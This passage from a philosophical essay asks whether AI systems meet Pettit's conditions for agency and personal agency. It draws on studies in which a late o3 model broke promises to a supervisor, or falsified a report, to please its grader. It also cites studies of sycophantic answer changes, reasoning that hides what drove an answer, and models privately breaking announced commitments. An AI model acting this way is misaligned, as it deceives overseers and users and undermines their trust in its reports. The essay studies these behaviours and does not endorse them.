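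In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to complete the task. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, a late version of o3 broke its promise 87 per cent of the time. When the documents said the reverse, it did so 9 per cent of the time. An early version broke its promise 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. Swapping the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version and by about 2 in the early one. Results were similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify a report.

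Fixing a system's beliefs can help to reveal its goals. Smith and colleagues had difficulty because they knew neither the beliefs nor the goals. Højmark and colleagues set the beliefs themselves and observed the actions, so they had only the goal to infer.

The method works only if the model holds the new beliefs, and Smith and colleagues warn that training on invented documents sometimes fails to instil them. A difference of 78 percentage points between the two copies is good evidence that the training instilled the beliefs, because otherwise the copies would have behaved alike. But a small difference could mean either that the model doesn't favour the grader or that it failed to recall the documents during the task. Højmark and colleagues looked for signs that later versions had merely absorbed the documents better, and concluded that this didn't adequately explain the trend.

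The study covered one training run, mostly with short tasks, so the results don't show what o3 would pursue over several days. The method also can't show whether a model pleases the grader as an end in itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Even so, the study is one of the clearest demonstrations that a language model's behaviour depends on beliefs and goals together. It also shows that although the weights don't pursue a goal by themselves, training can give them a tendency that many separate conversations then share.

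### Verdict on each candidate

The whole system is the best candidate for an agent. An assistant that completes tasks like the one with the bank statements is an agent by Pettit's conditions, at least for that kind of work. A single conversation without tools meets many of the conditions, but it can affect the world only through what its reader does. The weights are not an agent until something runs them. The character is better understood as a source of fairly stable goals and beliefs than as an additional agent.

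| Condition | Weights alone | Character across conversations | One conversation without tools | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A goal | No | General aims only | Partly | Yes |
| 2. Representations that guide behaviour | No | General beliefs only | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Goals and representations working together | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Rationality | No | Partly | Yes, in strong models | Yes, with strong models |
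| 5. Independent normal conditions | Not applicable | Hard to specify | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Systematic failures | Not applicable | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| 7. Varied situations | No | Partly | Partly | Yes, in software tasks |
| 8. Variable realization | Not applicable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9. The system's own organisation | No | No | Yes | Yes, unless a person dictates each step |

Variable realization is easier to establish here than in the game-playing networks. The assistant could learn from the wrong totals, a remark by the user or a note in a file that the bank puts the day first in dates. Each source would produce different internal activity but should lead to the same correction. No short mechanical rule covers all of these inputs and the edits that follow, so the system also meets Bennett's unity condition.

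It is less certain that assistants meet the sixth condition. Researchers have identified several interfering factors, including prompts and training that change the model's character and, in weaker models, the wording of a bet. But they have not shown that such factors explain most of an assistant's failures in long tasks. If an assistant often abandoned the bank-statement program for no identifiable reason, its successes would be much weaker evidence that it had a goal.

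Whether the model meets the ninth condition depends on the task. If the user had asked for a well-known programming exercise, the model might have reproduced a memorised solution, much as Block's tree would. But no stored solution covered her own statements and offline computer, so the model had to adapt its code to them.

We can be more confident that the whole system has a goal than we can be about which goal it has. The assistant might be pursuing a correct program, totals that match, or the approval of whoever checks them. The user could test this by supplying one total that she had added up wrong. An assistant that wanted a correct program should point out the error, while one that wanted only matching totals might add a special rule to produce the wrong figure. If the assistant pointed out the error only when it believed that whoever was checking rewarded honesty, approval would be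 the better explanation.

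## Whether an AI system can be a personal agent

Pettit gives a special status to personal agents, which can ask whether something is true and make up their minds about it, speak for themselves, and commit themselves to others. A dog can want its dinner and know where its bowl is, but it can't tell anyone what it will do next week. The assistant that wrote the bank-statement program might tell its user, "I'll check the December totals when the new statement arrives."

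A system without these abilities may still be an intentional agent. Pettit counts his bottle-righting robot as an agent, although it never speaks or makes promises. So an assistant that could not keep promises or give its real reasons would not be a personal agent, but it could still pursue a correct program in light of what it registers about the bank's dates.

In his 2014 paper, Pettit wrote that no animal or robot can approximate these abilities. This was reasonable for the robots of the time. Language models now at least appear to give reasons and make promises, and experiments with apes have cast doubt on his claim about animals.

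### Making up one's mind

A dog that sees a rabbit at once believes that there is a rabbit. In a 2025 interview on the podcast Mindscape, Pettit pointed out that the dog makes no effort to form this belief. By contrast, a person who can't tell whether a distant animal is a lion or a zebra may climb a rock to find out. Pettit reserves the word "thinking" for deliberate efforts like this, though he allows that animals think in a looser sense.

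According to Pettit (2019), in *Minds that Speak*, the abstracts of his Locke lectures at Oxford, reasoning takes more than forming a belief in response to evidence. Someone who sees a wet pavement may simply come to believe that it has rained. To reason to that conclusion, she also needs a belief about how the wet pavement supports it, which she might express with the word "so". If a friend then mentions that a street-cleaning lorry has just gone past, she can see why this matters to her conclusion.

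### Report, avowal and promise

A friend asks Mary whether she is going to tonight's game. Pettit distinguishes three kinds of answer by the excuses Mary could still make if she doesn't turn up.

| Mary's answer | "I was misled about my own attitude" | "I changed my mind" |
|---|---|---|
| Report: "I think I intend to go" | Available | Available |
| Avowal: "I'll be there" | Ruled out | Available |
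| Promise: "I promise to be there" | Ruled out | Ruled out |

When Mary reports her intention, she describes it much as she might describe someone else's, and she can be wrong about either. When she avows it, she is talking about what she will do that evening rather than about her mind, so she can't later excuse herself by saying she misread her own mind. If she promises, she also can't use a change of mind as an excuse, although something like a broken leg can still excuse her.

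Pettit explains the difference by pointing out that a speaker who gives up an excuse has more to lose if she fails, which gives other people a reason to believe her. He takes this sense of "commitment" from game theory, where a player can commit to a claim by staking money on it. He adds that people can promise what they will do but not what they will believe, because beliefs have to follow the evidence and nobody controls what the evidence will be.

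Mary can give up the first excuse because she has what Pettit calls a "maker's knowledge" of her intention. She knows what she intends because she has just settled it, as a novelist knows how her story ends. A company's authorised spokesperson has the same kind of knowledge when she announces that it will honour old tickets. Her announcement gives the company that intention, rather than describing one she discovered there, because the members go along with what she lays down.

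This also helps explain why Pettit thinks we detect personal agents by dealing with them. We could tell that a dog is after a rabbit just by watching it, but watching Mary wouldn't tell us much about whether she stands by her word. To find out, we would have to ask what she intends, give her reasons to reconsider, rely on her answer, and complain if she let us down.

### How conversation could create persons

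*When Minds Converse* is a long thought experiment about where these abilities come from. Pettit imagines "humanoids", creatures very like us who depend on one another to survive but have no language. They then acquire a simple language and use it to exchange information about their surroundings.

One humanoid asks another, who is standing higher up, what the animal in the distance is. He looks harder than he otherwise would have, sees that it is a lion, and tells her, so he learns something too. Once the humanoids notice that answering questions benefits whoever answers, they have a motive to ask themselves questions. In Pettit's view, this is how a social practice could become thinking. They also have a motive to be careful and truthful, since others will stop giving good information to anyone who gives them bad information.

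Disagreement also forces speakers to look for evidence and put it into words. In O'Madagain's illustration, one speaker says that the deer are in the valley and another says that they are on the mountain. The two speakers can't hunt together until they settle the matter. Humanoids come to make promises out of a similar need, because a humanoid who wants others to rely on him has to make his words credible. Others will urge him beforehand to keep his promise ("you can tell the truth") and reproach him if he breaks it ("you could have told the truth"). Pettit thinks that holding people responsible develops from these exchanges, and that a humanoid who comes to reproach himself has something like a conscience.

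O'Madagain notes that Pettit's argument avoids an objection from Fodor, who held that nobody could learn a word without already being able to think about what it stands for. Pettit claims that conversation makes the ability to weigh evidence worth developing, much as a cold climate makes thick fur worth having without producing it. He doesn't claim that words supply the thoughts.

Language models learned to converse very differently from Pettit's humanoids. They trained on text by people who could already judge and reason, and they did not risk losing a hunting partner if they were careless. So even if Pettit is right about the humanoids, a model's fluency is weak evidence that it makes judgments. Later training might supply the right sort of pressure if it rewards correct answers, but not if it rewards agreeable ones.

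### Apes that check again

O'Madagain's challenge to Pettit comes partly from his own experiments. In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* (2022), O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues showed great apes and children two windowed boxes, each containing a reward. One reward looked bigger, and the subject chose a box. The experimenters then turned the boxes to show a second window, and in some trials lenses made the other reward look bigger. Before choosing again, the subject could look into the boxes from above. Apes and five-year-olds looked from above more often when the two views conflicted, but three-year-olds did not.

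In a second experiment, the conflict came from a partner, who chose the box the subject believed was empty. This time even three-year-olds tended to check, while the apes largely ignored the disagreement. When the apes had no information of their own, they followed the partner's choice 63 per cent of the time, so they had not simply failed to notice their partners.

When the evidence conflicted, subjects were also more likely to look first in the place their earlier belief favoured. This suggests that they were comparing the old belief with the new evidence, not just reacting to surprise. The contrast between apes and young children is less secure than the separate results suggest, because it was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled the two experiments.

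O'Madagain concludes that the results support Pettit's account of how young humans learn to judge, but undermine the suggestion that learning to judge requires conversation. An animal that double-checks conflicting signs of its prey will catch more prey, even if no one ever disagrees with it.

Later work strengthens the case. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, found that chimpanzees revised their first belief when the new evidence against it was stronger than the evidence for it, and kept it when the new evidence was weaker. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026) describes a subtler test with 22 chimpanzees. Some of them chose a hiding place after seeing what looked like food through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed a picture of an apple stuck to a screen, which removed the reason for their choice without giving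 any evidence that the food was elsewhere. The chimpanzees changed their choice more often than when the screen turned out to be transparent.

In another of these experiments, chimpanzees did take account of a rival's choice. They changed their minds more often when only the rival had seen evidence than when only they had, though the result was barely significant (p = 0.043). Apes may therefore be less indifferent to disagreement than the 2022 study suggested.

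Pettit can accept much of this. He had already written in 2019 that speech is "perhaps not" necessary for judgment and reasoning but almost certainly is for commitment. The experiments are harder to reconcile with his statement that no animal can approximate a person's abilities, because an ape that leans over a box to see which reward is bigger is making a deliberate effort to settle a question. If judgment can exist without speech, speech might also exist without judgment, so we should test AI systems for each ability separately.

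### Reasons or pressure

A system that makes up its mind should change it because of evidence, not merely because somebody objects. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to give way to its users. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed their answers in 4 to 11 per cent of cases when asked "Are you sure?", which provides no evidence, and in 15 to 34 per cent when users insisted on something false. Under this pressure, 13 to 27.5 per cent of correct answers became wrong, and even OpenAI's o3 gave way in 18 per cent of trials.

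A model would be rational to move somewhat towards the view of a user who disagrees with it, because disagreement can be evidence. Suppose a model is 90 per cent sure that a total is right, and its user is three times as likely to dispute a wrong total as a right one. If she disputes this one, the odds that it is right fall from 9:1 to 3:1. The model should then be 75 per cent sure and keep its answer. It should switch only if she is more than nine times as likely to dispute a wrong total as a right one. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) similarly interprets factual sycophancy as moving further towards the user's belief than the evidence from that belief justifies.

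Stopping a model from ever changing its answer would not solve the problem, because the model would then ignore good evidence as well as pressure. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore measures, in four small open models, how often a user's unsupported opinion turns a right answer into a wrong one and how often real evidence turns a wrong answer into a right one. As its title indicates, reducing the first can also reduce the second. *BeliefScope* (2026) points out that studies of sycophancy usually vary the pressure on a model without independently varying the evidence, so they can't separate the effects of the two.

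Asking an assistant to keep notes seems to make it less likely to change its answers just to please the user. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), the assistant writes down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's reply. It can then compare any objection with its original reasons. Using notes doesn't count against the assistant's making up its own mind, just as it wouldn't for a person who takes notes into a meeting.

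The children's behaviour suggests a better test for assistants with tools. When a partner disagreed with them, many of the children looked inside the boxes before deciding. Likewise, if a user wrongly disputes a total, the assistant should reopen the bank statement and add up the figures again. How often assistants do this would be better evidence of judgment than how often they refuse to change their answers. Existing results show that models keep most of their correct answers under pressure but still give far too much weight to an unsupported assertion.

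### Knowing and explaining one's own mind

Models are often poor at describing their own internal processes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the pattern associated with a concept into a model's internal activity, then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Even with the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20 per cent of the time. Other Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that an earlier Claude model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When they asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard method of carrying the one.

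These are failures of report, whereas an avowal has to fit what the speaker then does. Mary can say "I'll be there" without first inspecting her brain, but she then has to turn up. Strong models do better by this standard, at least in short decisions. In Smolin and Wilder's study, the probabilities they stated fitted their decisions well.

A personal agent should also be able to state the reasons it actually acts on. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

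If a hint decides the answer and the model offers some other reason, a critic can refute that reason without changing the answer. Conversation then can't correct the model in the way Pettit thinks it corrected the humanoids. People also have this weakness. In a 1977 study, shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. So occasional failures don't disqualify a model. We could measure the problem more directly by refuting the reasons a model gives and recording how often it then changes its conclusion.

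### Keeping a commitment

For Pettit, a promise can help a speaker stick to an intention because the speaker expects to benefit from keeping the promise, partly through a reputation for reliability. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine leading models in six standard games, each played only once, that offered little benefit of this kind. The models publicly announced what they would do and could then privately do something else. They departed from their announcements in about 56.6 per cent of scenarios. Some departures were selfish, while others helped everyone, helped others at the model's own expense, or hurt everyone.

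This was a hard test, and many people would also break promises in a game they played only once. Most of the models broke promises without mentioning it, which is more worrying. Written reasoning often leaves out what drives a decision, so the promises may still have had some influence. But a person who takes a promise seriously will usually feel some need to justify breaking it.

The o3 experiment by Højmark and colleagues suggests that a promise by itself can have little effect on what a model does. Whether a late version of o3 kept its promise to a supervisor depended mostly on what it believed its grader wanted.

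*Empty Commitments* (2026) examines cases in which an assistant promises something that its set-up rules out. For example, an assistant without memory between conversations may tell a user that it will remember her preference next time, and one that stops running when she closes the window may offer to check something tomorrow. These promises fail because the assistant could never have kept them, not because it gave in to temptation or changed its mind. Searle's theory of speech acts treats a promise as defective if the speaker can't do what they promise, so these promises are defective from the start.

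Keeping a promise also involves knowing who can cancel it. If an assistant in a group chat promises Ann that it will send her some figures on Friday, Ann can release it from the promise, but her colleague Bob can't. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that smaller models kept a promise even after the person they made it to had released them, while larger ones dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to. Nearly all the models also resumed a cancelled promise when a bystander told them to. The paper recommends a rule about who may release the agent, along with a ledger in which the agent records its promises.

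An AI system could keep a promise that the model can't keep within a single conversation if it had a ledger to record the promise and a program to restart the model when the promise is due. Companies similarly use contracts and calendars so they don't have to rely on one employee's memory. Continuity between sessions is therefore mostly an engineering problem.

It is harder to say what an assistant stands to lose by breaking its word. Some philosophers argue that chatbots can't make genuine assertions because they have no interests, so losing credibility isn't bad for them. Pettit's account seems to require less. A company has no feelings, but it loses customers when it breaks promises, and this makes its goals harder to achieve. An assistant would have a similar reason to keep its word if its goals depended on people's continued trust, but not if it began every conversation with a clean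 record.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes measuring a system's commitment to a norm by whether it changes its strategy suitably when its own resources change, and by the constraints under which it stops doing so. For example, if an assistant committed to accuracy suddenly has half its usual time, it should find a quicker way to check the totals instead of dropping the check. This is a useful test of how strong a commitment is, but a commitment to accuracy in general is not the same as owing something to a particular person. The philosopher Iwan Williams, who discussed intention-like states on the AITEC podcast, also treats commitment as a mark of intention, and thinks that current models resemble agents with intentions in some respects but not in others.

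Pettit's 2014 statement now looks too strong for machines as well as for apes. Current assistants approximate judgment and avowal fairly well in short tasks, but they are much further from being agents whose promises people can rely on.

### Chatbots as social agents

In *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents*, AbuMusab assumes that chatbots are already agents of some kind and argues that the capacity to converse is enough to make them social agents. To converse, in his sense, a chatbot must give coherent and relevant replies, cope with unexpected turns for a reasonable length of time, and do so reasonably often (he suggests about 70 per cent of the time). This excludes customer-service bots that only offer menus.

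One of AbuMusab's examples is understanding hints, as when John asks Jane whether she is coming to a party and she replies that she has to babysit. GPT-4 correctly interpreted such hints 84 per cent of the time, compared with 86 to 92 per cent for people. AbuMusab answers the objection that social agents need intentions or concern for others by saying that social agency has several dimensions and comes in degrees. He reasons that infants and some animals have limited social agency, so chatbots can too.

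He is right that something can take part in social life without being a person, and he doesn't claim that chatbots are morally responsible. But his conditions don't require a chatbot to stand by anything it says. It could tell John that the party is a good idea and tell Jane that it is a bad one, and both conversations would count in its favour. Pettit's humanoids became persons because others held them to their word, but a chatbot can converse without anyone holding it to what it says.

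The difference matters to users. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2025) argues that people fail to respect themselves when they show chatbots the respect due to someone who can make claims on them and recognise their claims in return. The argument has more force for a user who stays up late because she feels she owes a companion chatbot her company than for one who says "please" out of habit, which seems harmless.

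### Who is bound by an assistant's promise

Suppose an airline's chatbot promises a customer a refund. According to Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, most philosophers who have written about chatbots' speech treat the chatbot as a proxy, so the promise comes from the company or person behind it. A Canadian tribunal took a similar line in 2024, when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a bereavement fare, although the airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Pettit's account of group agents supports this result, because a company that lets a chatbot answer its customers has given it some authority to speak for the company.

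Löhr accepts the proxy view for simple purchases but not for assistants that keep learning from their users. He imagines an owner who tells her assistant to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. The manufacturer warned her that the assistant would need about a year to learn her habits, and the device isn't defective, so Löhr thinks she has no complaint against the company. Yet somebody seems to owe her an apology, and only the assistant is left. He concludes that we must either extend our notion of responsibility to such assistants, which he prefers, or accept that they don't really promise anything and that we have no words for what they do.

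I don't think the company is excused just because the assistant is still learning. A restaurant can't disown a booking because the waiter who took it was still in training. The company chose to sell an assistant that answers "Ok, sure!" to requests it can't yet reliably carry out. We can also describe what happened by saying that the assistant produced a sentence that led its owner to expect a hot dinner.

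Löhr is right, however, that the company's liability leaves something out, since a refund isn't the same as the assistant standing by its word. Likewise, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) think in *Beyond Bullshit* that an apology takes linguistic agency to perform and moral agency to matter. If the assistant apologises for the cold food and forgets the oven again the next day, the apology has done little for the owner.

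Who is bound therefore depends on the promise. If a company has authorised an assistant to offer refunds, the company is bound. If the assistant promises to check the December totals, the model's weights can't be bound, because they store no record of the promise and serve thousands of other users. The whole system could be bound if it had a record of the promise and its user could hold it to that promise. When an assistant promises to remember something and has no memory, perhaps nobody is bound to remember it, but the company should still be accountable for selling a product that makes such promises.

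List recommends that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents or somebody else has taken on the liability. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer and can divide up. A legislature could, for instance, require a compensation fund for broken promises without giving assistants any rights. Such a law would settle who pays, but it couldn't make an assistant a personal agent in Pettit's sense. To be one, an assistant that had promised to check the December totals would have to do so when the statement arrived, or be able to tell its user truthfully why it hadn't.
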